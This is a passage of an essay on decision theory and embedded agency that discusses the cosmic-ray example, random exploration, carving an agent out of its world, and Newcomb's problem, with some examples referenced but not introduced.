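No real machine can be sure that its hardware will work, but this uncertainty does not necessarily help. Yudkowsky and Soares describe someone choosing between $1 and $100 who would take the $100 only if a cosmic ray struck her brain, and would then need a $1,000 hospital check-up. An evidential reasoner who knows this about herself expects to lose $900 by taking the $100, so she takes the $1, which keeps it true that she would take the $100 only if a cosmic ray struck her.

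Another remedy is to make the program occasionally try each act at random, so that it learns the consequences. Demski and Garrabrant object that an unpredictable act can have different results from the same act done regularly. Suppose an interviewer who is an excellent judge of character is hiring a security guard. The interviewer won't hire someone whose policy is to steal, but can't foresee a single random theft, so a guard who commits one may get away with it. The guard therefore can't learn from that theft what a policy of stealing would lead to.

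People looking at the program from outside can easily see that it should take the $10. They can cut the program out of its world, put another in the hole and compare the results. Demski and Garrabrant say that most of the work is making the hole, because it requires deciding which part of the world is the agent. If the world contains two copies of Emmy, the hole might fit one copy or both. *Notes on Can you control the past* holds that if many machines run your algorithm, there is no further fact about which one is you. That would favour removing all of them together, but a causal decision theorist can reply that this body will collect the money and that its movements don't affect the others.

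Demski and Garrabrant argue that even if agents simply invent their alternatives, so that none is correct, we still have to explain how real agents choose well. People take the $10 without difficulty, even if they are certain that they will. Some ways of inventing alternatives are also clearly worse than others, since one of them makes a program give up $5. Comparing payoffs can't settle Newcomb's problem in the same way, though. Priya gets more on average if her model lets the prediction change with her choice, but causal decision theorists have always known this and still take both boxes.
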